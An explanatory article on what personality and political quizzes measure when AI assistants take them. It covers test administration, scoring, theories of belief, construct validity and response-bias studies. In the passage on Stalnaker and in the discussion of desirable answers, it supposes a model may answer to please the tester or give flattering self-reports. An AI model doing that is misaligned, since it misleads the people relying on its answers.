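# What personality and political quizzes measure when an AI assistant takes them

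## How does an AI assistant take a personality or political quiz?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Developers build these models in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token across a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model will continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, called post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers until it behaves like an assistant. The chatbots that the public uses are all post-trained models.

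People started giving ChatGPT political quizzes within weeks of its release in November 2022. Personality inventories, value surveys and test batteries followed, including the one in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which covers 22 models and 9,642 test entries. The results are usually reported in the words we would use for a person who filled in the same form, for example that one model is agreeable, another is secular, and most are left of centre. But a model doesn't fill in a form the way a person does, and somebody has to decide many details of the process before there is a score.

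### The questionnaires

Personality psychologists often summarize the differences between people with five broad traits, the Big Five. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (2017), call them Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Negative Emotionality (the older name is Neuroticism) and Open-Mindedness. Their inventory has 60 short phrases that complete the sentence "I am someone who...", such as "Is dependable, steady". Respondents rate each phrase from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the ratings give a score for each trait and for 15 narrower facets. These phrases are self-report items, which means respondents answer them about themselves. Some items, such as "Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up" (from the full list in EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*), are harder to apply to software than others.

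The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed questionnaires about what people consider important. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, each item describes a person ("Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him"), and respondents rate how much that person resembles them on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The answers produce scores for ten values, including self-direction, conformity, security and power. Some people rate everything as important, so Schwartz recommends subtracting a respondent's own average from each value score to show their relative priorities. Researchers sometimes use these terms to report results for chatbots. A researcher interviewed in Smith School of Business' *the culture clash with AI bots* said that, as of February 2025, Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek were concerned with following rules, while other bots were more interested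 in self-direction.

The Political Compass Test is a website that the journalist Wayne Brittenden launched in 2000. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The Political Typology Quiz of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has 16 questions and sorts people into groups along a single line, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". Pew says it relies heavily on either-or questions because it wants to see how people's values are organised rather than how strongly they hold them.

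The World Values Survey has compared moral and political attitudes in about a hundred countries since 1981. One of its statements is that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Social scientists use its results to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from "survival" values (economic and physical security first) to "self-expression" values (tolerance, civil rights, the environment). People complete the other instruments alone, but this survey uses an interviewer, who is absent when a model takes it. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that the interviewer talks to the subject and records a whole number for each question, mostly from 1 to 10.

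### One administration, step by step

The tester puts each item into a fixed text called a template. The templates used by Röttger and colleagues have up to four parts: a question that asks for the model's opinion, the proposition, the list of options, and an instruction to pick one, which makes the item a forced choice. Wording varies widely between research groups. One template in *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) describes the task as a psychological evaluation, requires a rating with no other text, and adds "If unsure, make your best guess." *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) lets the model answer N/A where an item has no stable equivalent in an AI system. A model that would decline to rate its own tidiness when N/A is allowed has to give a number under the template from *The Unsampled Truth*.

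Then the tester decides what else the model sees. Some open a fresh conversation for every item. Others, like *The Personality Trap* (2026), put the whole questionnaire into one prompt and ask for all the answers in one structured reply. In a shared conversation the earlier answers are part of the text that the model continues, so a model that has just called itself outgoing has a reason to call itself talkative three lines later, whatever it would have answered cold. Fresh conversations remove that source of consistency. (People do remember their earlier answers, so neither arrangement is obviously the "human" one.)

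A model first produces a probability for every possible next token. The tester can look at the probabilities of the answer options, if the developer exposes them, or let the program draw a token and record it. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0, by convention, it always takes the most likely token.

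Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to the answer 4, 0.4 to the answer 2 and 0.1 to the answer 3 on a five-point item. The average weighted by probability is 3.1, about neutral. At temperature 0 the model answers 4 every time. At temperature 0.7 it answers 4 in about 55% of runs and 2 in about 40%. All three results correctly describe the same model. Röttger and colleagues used temperature 0. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), which applies scales of authoritarianism and moral values, used both 0 and 1 to see the extremes. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* compared the likeliest answer with sampled ones, and a number given alone with a number given after written reasoning, since reasoning first may change the answer.

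At any temperature above 0, an assistant can answer the same question differently each time, so testers run the quiz several times, for example three or ten, and average the answers or take the most frequent one.

Sometimes the model refuses to answer, typically on the grounds that an AI has no political preferences. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, asked again up to ten times. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) allows five more attempts and then drops the item from the analysis. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* tried several prompts beforehand and kept the one that drew the fewest refusals and the most scorable replies. This is a sensible way to complete a dataset, but a prompt chosen because it gets answers won't necessarily get representative ones.

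When an assistant replies in free text, a person or a program must match the reply to one of the quiz's options. Rozado used another language model, GPT-3.5, to do this, and its choices agreed with his own on 93% of the 119 replies he checked. *Framing the Narrative* has three models rate each short reply on a five-point scale, without being shown which model wrote it, and takes the median.

### Scoring four items by hand

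Sociability, a facet of Extraversion in the BFI-2, has only four items, so every step of the scoring can be shown. According to the scoring key in the questionnaire collection of LCBC-UiO (2023), two of the items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them lowers the Sociability score. On a scale from 1 to 5, the score for a reverse-keyed item is 6 minus the answer. The table shows two invented respondents, one whose answers vary with the item and one that answers 4 ("agree a little") to every item.

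| Item | Key | Varied answers | Score | Always 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is outgoing, sociable | normal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tends to be quiet | reversed | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Is sometimes shy, introverted | reversed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Is talkative | normal | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | | | **4.0** | | **3.0** |

Without the reversal, the respondent that agrees with everything would have scored 4.0 and looked as sociable as the first respondent. With the reversal, its yes-answers cancel out and it scores 3.0, the midpoint. Soto and John balanced their scales because some people tend to agree with statements whatever the content. But a score of 3.0 can come from a moderately sociable respondent or from one that ignored the items, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which.

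Psychologists judge a test by several standards, and the differences between them matter when a machine takes the test. Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree. Construct validity is how well the test measures what it is named after, such as whether a Sociability score reflects sociability. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts behaviour outside the test, such as who starts conversations at a party. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms is perfectly reliable but has no validity. Soto and John compared people's BFI-2 scores with other established measures and with reports from peers who knew the respondents. Those checks don't carry over to a language model just because it received the same 60 phrases.

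### What such tests report

Rozado's survey, from December 2023 and January 2024, is old for this field, but later testers still copy its procedure. He gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models ten times each, for a total of 2,640 completed tests. He cleared the conversation before each item and put the item between an introduction and a closing instruction. A program picked both at random from a set of neutral wordings, so that no single phrasing could push all the answers one way. He set the temperature to 0.7 wherever he could.

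On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one, which makes them left-leaning and libertarian. Most of the other tests also put them left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of the same models as centrist. Rozado treats it as an outlier, which is reasonable given the results of the other tests. Since the models and method were the same, the difference must come from the test's items and where its designers put the centre, so a "left of centre" result is always relative to the particular quiz.

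Each model's ten scores looked consistent. Rozado measured their spread as a percentage of their average, and the median for conversational models was 6.7%, though this measure is rough because it depends on where a scale has its zero. On average 11% of replies gave no usable answer, but for GPT-4 the figure was 33%. Rozado repeated those items until the model picked an answer, so GPT-4's position on the chart is based only on its usable replies. When he dropped the closing instruction, allowed longer answers and lowered the temperature, the share of unusable replies rose to 20% but the scores hardly changed, which is some evidence that his particular wording wasn't producing the result.

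Rozado also tested five base models and found no clear political leaning, but he calls this result inconclusive. 42% of the replies were unusable, and his automatic reader agreed with him on only 56% of a sample of the base models' replies. The result therefore doesn't establish that post-training creates the political leaning.

In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that every model except Talkie, which was trained on texts published before 1931, fell in the self-expression half of the survey's map. It also reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash scored further in that direction than Sweden, the country with the highest score. A Czech report, Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, says the questions were in English and quotes the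 magazine's finding that the models are often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed.

A country's dot on the map is the average of many people who disagree with each other, and plenty of individual Swedes lie well beyond Sweden's dot. A model past Sweden may therefore hold a position that is quite ordinary among living people. A nation made up of copies of that model would be odd, though, and perhaps that is the comparison to worry about, since millions of people put questions to the same few models.

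The models also lay far apart. In *AI Worldviews*, the investor Tunguz (2026) reads the chart as placing OpenAI's GPT-4o very close to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, while R1 and DeepSeek's later V4 Flash sit at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular. If that is right, you can predict little about a model's position from the company or country that produced it.

*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the American think tank Brookings, describes a smaller exercise in which seven chatbots took two quizzes, the Political Compass and Pew's typology. The researchers took their prompt from Rozado. It opens with "Give me a sense of your preferences" and then asks for the option the model thinks "most appropriate", which is arguably a different question. They used a new chat for each item, ran it three times and kept the most frequent answer. When a chatbot refused,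 they told it again to choose, up to five times. Nearly all chose an option after one or two repeats, but Gemini didn't. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused far more often than its predecessor and sometimes explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the tester insisted.

The mainstream chatbots that answered came out left-leaning again, apart from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's test, but on Pew's quiz it came out as an "establishment liberal". Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, scored as the most conservative on both quizzes, but its answers differed between repeats on 42.5% of the questions. The Brookings researchers kept only the most frequent answer, which gives Arya a single firm position on the chart, and they acknowledge that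 this hides the inconsistency.

### Who relies on the scores

The Trump administration's 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tries to restrict federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Officials need a way to measure neutrality to apply such a rule, but Brookings knows of no shared industry standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own tests of political bias, partly because, OpenAI argues, quiz questions are little like what users ask. Tunguz suggests that companies consider a model's worldview, as well as its price and speed, before buying it for work such as marketing.

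In 2026 a team led by Stephanie Brandl gave several models the candidate tests that Danish voters use to compare politicians. Their answers placed them at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative (University of Copenhagen, 2026, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*). The team also had chatbots recommend parties to fictitious voters. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and the right-wing, free-market Liberal Alliance, which would have been hard to predict from the quiz results alone.

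Some researchers use the model as a stand-in for human respondents. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), a model receives a real person's answers to 20 Big Five items, then fills in other psychological scales as that person. The score is supposed to describe the person, so any leaning of the model's own contaminates it. A regulator or a buyer wants to measure only the model's leaning. Both need to know how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the way it was asked. *The Ethics Engine* gives an example of what a tester could conclude from a finished run: "This prompt plus GPT-4 looks mildly authoritarian." Newspapers and procurement rules leave out "This prompt plus," which raises the question of whether the score still describes the model without that qualification.

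## What would make a quiz answer evidence of a belief?

Suppose a chatbot is given the Political Compass proposition "the freer the market, the freer the people" and picks "disagree". Reporting this as a fact about the model alone, rather than about the model and this prompt together, implies that the answer comes from something that carries over to other conversations. That might be a belief, but a model can arrive at the same "disagree" in at least three other ways, and each should lead us to expect different behavior from it later.

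### Four explanations of one answer

A belief here means a state that makes a model answer, argue and act as if something were true or right, consistently across wordings and situations. This working definition leaves aside whether the model is conscious. If a model answers "disagree" on a quiz because of a belief, the same opinion should also appear outside quizzes.

A framing effect occurs when the way a tester asks a question changes the answer, although the content stays the same. For example, a model might disagree with a claim presented as a bare slogan but agree when the tester presents the same claim as a question from a student.

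A trained default is the response a model tends to give when nothing in the prompt directs it otherwise, because training favoured it. For example, a model might default to answers that are wary of markets because the people who rated its answers during post-training preferred them. A recommendation default, which matters especially for personality tests, is a tendency to give the answer the model would recommend as an adviser, even when the question is about the model itself. A chatbot has no room to tidy, but it may strongly disagree that it "leaves a mess, doesn't clean up", because it would advise people to tidy up.

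A response-format artifact is an answer caused by how the quiz requires the model to respond. The model may favour one end of the scale or one option label regardless of what the item says, or it may take a side only because the forced-choice format allowed no other reply.

| Check | Belief | Framing effect | Trained default | Format artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester changes the wording | Same position | Position moves with the wording | Same position, as long as the new wording still triggers the habit | Same option, unless the options change too |
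| The tester reverses the item | Answer flips | Flips if the frame stays the same | Flips if training tied the default to the content | Answer doesn't flip |
| The model answers freely | Same position, with reasons that fit it | Position depends on how the open question leans | The habitual reply, which may be a balanced overview | Leaning shrinks or disappears |
| The model acts in another conversation | Choices fit the answer | Choices fit only under a similar frame | Choices fit where the task resembles the training | No connection |
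| The tester tries the base model | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Leaning is weaker or absent, if post-training installed it | The same pull towards an option may appear |

One row is rarely enough to identify the cause of a score, and a real score can have more than one cause. Reversing the items exposes format artifacts well, but it doesn't separate a belief from a content-based default, since both pass easily. Testing the base model is the least helpful check for belief, because a model could form a belief in either stage of training. This check is also hard to run, as the unusable replies Rozado got showed. If a score comes from a recommendation default, the model's answer to "Do you keep things tidy?" should match its answer to "Should people keep things tidy?", and the same should be true of questions about activities the model can't take part in.

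A belief should affect the assistant's answers in more contexts than a trained default would, and this is the main difference we would expect to see between them. Philosophers disagree about what beliefs are, and so about whether a default that affected answers in enough contexts would count as a belief.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends the view that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think a little less of a friend who wears them. If the pattern holds robustly across many situations, the person has the belief, whatever is going on in their brain.

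The pattern includes conscious feelings, which a model may lack, so Schwitzgebel introduces "belief*" for the behavioural part alone. A model has a belief* that P if it consistently outputs P when asked about it directly, and often does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing. It rarely denies P or claims not to know. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply some Q that matters to the text, it commonly outputs Q or moves into a state that makes Q easier to output later. All of this stays fairly stable unless evidence against P turns up.

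A quiz tests how a model answers a direct question, and repeating the question in new words gives some evidence of whether the answer is stable. But a quiz doesn't test whether the model applies the view where it is relevant or draws conclusions from it. For example, a model that rejected a pro-market slogan may or may not raise matching concerns when a user asks it to improve a plan for deregulating taxis.

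Schwitzgebel tried a few cases in early 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes declined to say. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron and then arrived at cobalt in the same reply. He concluded that the models probably had no belief on either matter, though they were stable enough about Paris being the capital of France. Later models may do better on the periodic table, but the waffle question is closer to what a personality quiz asks.

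Schwitzgebel adds that a belief, like a personality trait, is a set of dispositions. An extravert, for example, is someone disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do. This makes personality items harder to interpret than political ones. A respondent can sincerely believe "I am talkative" and in fact be terse, whereas a model that consistently argues and acts against free markets already has most of the dispositions that make up that opinion. To find out whether a model is talkative, a tester should observe it in conversation.

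A sincere statement doesn't settle what a person believes either. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as though they weren't. He calls this person's state of belief "in-between", and many models may be in a similar state on many quiz items.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an older definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. So the same belief can produce different answers, depending on what the respondent wants. If post-training has left a model disposed to please whoever wrote the prompt, its "disagree" to a statement about markets may reflect a guess about what the tester wants to hear rather than a belief about markets.

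### Belief as the best prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied belief to prediction. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict its behaviour from them. If this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, then on Dennett's view it really is a believer, and no further fact about its insides is needed to make it one.

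Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes chatbots as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that this account is too broad. It would mean that ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, quasi-desires to know more about its users, when there seems to be a difference in kind between ELIZA and a modern model.

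One way to answer this is to test whether a supposed belief can account for many outputs at once. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gives the higher result. For each case, they collected 16 outputs, including a numerical probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, could account for all 16.

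For each decision they fitted the equation

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A positive β means that a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β, so this value gives its threshold for acting. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse.

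They also varied how the decision was framed. A bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, which means when the event's probability, p, is above one third. A tester can instead tell the model to act above a probability of 33%, or say that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. These are all the same problem for a respondent that maximises its expected points. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act in the bet version, but such differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

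This experiment is good evidence that some models have beliefs in Dennett's sense about matters of fact. It doesn't establish that they have values or personalities in the same sense, because every question had a true answer for the model to estimate. The design suggests that a political version would need one number for a model's economic leaning that predicts its essays and budget advice as well as its quiz answers. Agreement among 62 quiz answers in the same format is much easier to produce.

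### Belief as something inside the model

Other philosophers hold a representational view of belief. In Schwitzgebel's summary, quoted by Downes (2025), a person believes something if their mind contains a representation of it and that representation has the right sort of influence on their thinking. Schwitzgebel himself rejects this view as a "cartoon sketch of the mind". Moore and Botterill (2023) reject his dispositional alternative in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* and dispute that it handles in-between cases better.

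*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a practical reason for looking inside a model. Researchers can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money. They can, however, read and change a model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A common tool for reading them is a probe, a small separate program meant to detect from the activations alone whether the model is treating a sentence as true or false. The paper sets four requirements, all matters of degree, for calling what a probe finds belief-like.

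- Accuracy: on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation should mostly match the truth.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rephrasing. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations should work across subjects, from cities to numbers to job candidates.
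- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can check this by flipping the representation and seeing whether the answers get worse in the expected way.

Probes have failed to meet these requirements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of an earlier group's probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

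The accuracy requirement is hard to apply to quiz items. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from the test set because nobody can mark the answers, and that rules out most of the Political Compass. A researcher would have to develop the probe on plain facts and then assume uniformity to use it on political claims, but Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity even between closely related kinds of statement. They also note that on plain facts, "true" coincides with "believed by most Westerners", so a probe could be detecting either. Which one it detects could decide the result on an item about markets or sexual morality.

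### Whose belief would it be?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, doubt that the model is the right thing to credit with beliefs at all. A model continues a text, and in a chat the text contains a helpful assistant, so the model plays that part. Given a different opening it would play a rejected lover. They compare this to the game of 20 questions. If you ask a chatbot to think of an object, it doesn't settle on one. It produces yes-or-no answers that fit the earlier answers, and if you regenerate the final reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. (They note that a hidden monologue in which the chatbot writes the object down would fix this.)

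A quiz could work the same way. The assistant might have no opinion about markets until the first run produces one, and the rest of the conversation might then stay consistent with the character who holds it. Shanahan and colleagues say there is no authentic voice underneath, and that it is "role-play all the way down".

If Shanahan and colleagues are right that a language model role-plays characters, its answers should agree within a conversation, vary between conversations, and shift a lot when the prompt suggests another character. But their 2023 paper concentrates on base models. Post-training makes one character far more likely than the others, and an assistant that plays the same character in nearly every conversation will answer a quiz much as a believer would. The belief would then belong to the character, which is what people talk to anyway. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say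 that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play has real effects.

Chalmers instead ties his quasi-agents to the individual conversation and its memory. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Still, answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped predict decisions made after another. So in these factual cases, a belief belonged partly to the model and partly to the conversation. A tester who averages a quiz over many fresh conversations is trying to measure the part that the conversations share.

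### What validity requires

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, since nobody can see extraversion directly. A committee of the American Psychological Association coined the term construct validity, and Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in a classic 1955 article. *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) quotes a definition that says construct validation is involved whenever testers interpret a test as a measure of something that is not "operationally defined". If "economic score" only means the number that the Political Compass website prints, a chatbot's score can't be wrong. Anyone who calls the chatbot left-wing is claiming more than that and needs evidence for it.

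Much of the evidence comes from what psychologists call the nomological net, the set of relations a trait should have to other traits and measures. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) uses intelligence as an example. A new intelligence test should correlate with the established ones. If somebody invents a trait called "smartness" that correlates strongly with intelligence and predicts job success equally well, they haven't found anything new.

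*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that validity theory relies too much on meaning and correlation. It defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, a quiz measures a political attitude in AI models only if the models have such an attitude and it drives their answers. A correlation between quiz answers and other behaviour is not enough to show this. For example, if a developer's raters reward progressive-sounding replies, its models may come out left of centre on quizzes and also write left-leaning essays. A political attitude could produce that correlation, but so could two separate habits that the raters happened to reward.

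A test that passes for people still has to pass again for models. Sühr and colleagues explain the condition, measurement invariance, with a formula. Let W be the trait, X the answers and v the group of respondents. The test is invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w),

where F is the distribution of the answers. Once you know how much of the trait a respondent has, it should make no difference to the expected answers which group the respondent comes from. A person and a chatbot who are equally sociable should be equally likely to give a 4 to "Is talkative". If training has pushed all of the chatbot's flattering ratings up by a point, its 4 is worth a human 3, and comparing it with human averages will mislead us. Psychologists check this even when they move a test from one group of people to another.

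Sühr and colleagues ran the check with the BFI-2 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. They collected 100 completed questionnaires in each set-up, either giving the model different personas or fixing its first answer, because its answers otherwise varied too little to analyse. When people take the BFI-2, their answers group the items into five sets that match the five traits, with the reverse-keyed items at the opposite end. None of the models' answers showed this structure.

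These models are old and current ones may do better, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Sühr and colleagues conclude that either such models don't have personality as psychologists define it for people, or the tests measure something else in them. They allow that a model might have a stable character of its own kind, but then a questionnaire written for people isn't the way to measure it. A political quiz needs its own check, whatever the result on the Big Five.

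### Is the choice a false one?

People learn their opinions from parents, teachers, newspapers and friends, and still hold them. Someone who grew up in a social democratic family and has voted that way for fifty years has political beliefs, even if a different upbringing would have produced different ones. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) states that a model doesn't hold beliefs or opinions and instead mirrors patterns it has learned from human language. But learning those patterns from people doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs, because the same argument would rule out nearly all human opinions.

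Herrmann and Levinstein give a more careful version of this reply when they discuss the claim that a model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. They say the claim confuses what training rewarded with how the system earns the reward. Evolution rewarded reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth, at least in some areas, because doing so helped them reproduce. Schwitzgebel goes further and says that if the dispositions are in place, it doesn't matter how they got there.

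An answer can be both a "trained default" and a "belief", because the first term describes where the answer comes from and the second describes what the underlying state does now. Two models might be trained on the same thousand examples of scepticism about free markets. One learns to tick "disagree" on a quiz but shows no trace of the opinion elsewhere. The other raises the matching concerns when it reviews a business plan, notices when its arguments conflict, and changes its mind if a user brings good evidence. Despite their shared history, only the second model has a belief, at least in the working sense.

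This answers the objection to only one of the alternatives. If the answer depends on the framing or on the order of the options, the model has no stable position on markets that could be called a belief, however it came by its habits. With a recommendation default, the model may well have a belief, but not about itself. A model that denies leaving a mess may believe that people ought to tidy up, and the personality test scores its answer as a fact about the model.

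Khetan and Khetan's results fit the dispositional view better than their remark about beliefs does. They put eight models through 20 role-played political scenarios with rising pressure to take a side. On a 200-point scale, the models' political alignment moved by an average of 0.61 points between the first stage and the fourth, and no model moved by more than 8.5. These results don't prove belief, because the three language models that did the scoring included Claude, which was also being tested, and because the answers became more sensitive to paraphrase in later stages. But Schwitzgebel could accept these numbers and count them as evidence for a belief*.

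The origin of an answer still matters as evidence. If we learn that a developer trained its model on the Political Compass itself, the model's score on that quiz is weaker evidence of its opinions, just as exam marks are weaker evidence of what students know if they had already seen the questions. The model may still hold the opinions it gave, but we would have to ask it different questions to find out.

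## Do the scores reflect the statements or the answer format?

Most Big Five inventories include reverse-keyed items, which measure the same trait with statements worded in the opposite direction. A calm respondent should agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things". If a model marks "agree" for both, we learn little about how calm it is. It may just have what psychologists call a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one option label.

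Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimated how much of the difference between models comes from such a bias. They gave 56 models 29 instruments (their word for a scale or task that measures one trait) covering personality and willingness to take risks, and compared the answers with those of large human samples. They provide strong evidence that rankings of models on these tests mostly reflect response bias, but weaker evidence on whether the models share a personality.

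### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a sum of parts:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5) and θ is the respondent's real level of the trait, on the same scale. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement counts towards the high end of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive if the respondent favours high numbers and negative if it favours low ones. The noise ε differs from item to item.

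Over many items the noise mostly cancels. The average answer to the forward items, F, is then θ + b. The average raw answer to the reverse items, R, is 2m − θ + b. The trait has opposite signs in the two averages and the bias has the same sign, so subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a chatbot's answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, average 4.2 on the forward items for Extraversion and 3.6 on the reverse items. A tester who used only the forward items would report a score of 4.2 and describe the chatbot as outgoing. One who used only the reverse items would subtract 3.6 from 6, report 2.4, and describe it as rather withdrawn. Using equal numbers of both gives a trait estimate of (4.2 + 2.4)/2 = 3.3, slightly above the midpoint of 3. The chatbot's bias is the average of its raw answers minus the midpoint,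 or (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9.

The bias estimate also helps with the respondent that answered 4 to all the Sociability items and scored 3.0. Its F and R are both 4, so its bias is 1, whereas a moderately sociable respondent that read the items would have a bias near 0. (A respondent that answers 3 to everything still passes as a moderate one.)

These formulas count any agreement or disagreement with both a statement and its opposite as bias. An assistant trained to deny having feelings might reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". That would be a sensible reading of the statements, but the formulas would count it as a strong negative bias. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a body or a will of one's own. Whatever the assistant's reason for rejecting both statements, it would look very calm on the forward items and very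 anxious on the reverse items, so the test would still fail to measure its calmness.

Balanced items still leave some bias in the trait estimate. A respondent that gives socially desirable answers will say that it stays calm and deny that it worries, and both answers shift the estimate in the same direction.

### Differences between models and between people

For the Big Five, Meyer and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item inventory in which 40 to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They had existing answers from 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, a rough measure of its size). The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation at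 temperature 0.

The main test is the correlation ρ between F and R across respondents. If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with a high forward average should have a low reverse average, and ρ is negative. If they differ mostly in bias, both averages rise together, and ρ is positive. Write V(θ) for the variance of the trait between respondents and V(b) for the variance of the bias. With the noise averaged out and the trait independent of the bias,

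ρ = (V(b) − V(θ)) / (V(b) + V(θ)),

and the share of the differences that is due to bias, V(b) / (V(b) + V(θ)), works out as (1 + ρ)/2.

Among people, ρ for Neuroticism was −0.82, so bias accounts for (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, of the differences. Among models, ρ was +0.68, so bias accounts for 84%. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 9 to 16% of the differences among people and 81 to 90% among models.

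Five of the models gave the same number in reply to all 300 items, which is an extreme case of response bias. When Meyer and colleagues left these models out, the correlations fell but stayed between +0.55 and +0.74, which still implies a bias share of roughly 78 to 87%.

Larger open-weight models had slightly less bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness and was about double it on Openness and Extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared them with the average person, to remove the noise in individual answers, and found the proprietary models more biased on every trait. This comparison is harsh on the models because averaging also cancels the biases of people who lean in opposite directions.

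They then scored each respondent separately on the forward and reverse items of the personality and risk instruments that had enough of both. On their index of overall bias, which rises as the two profiles diverge, people averaged 0.09, the proprietary models 0.23 and the open-weight models 0.48. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 were among the models whose profiles differed substantially between the two sets of items. Ten proprietary models are too few for firm statistics, so these figures are best read as describing what was on sale in April and May 2026.

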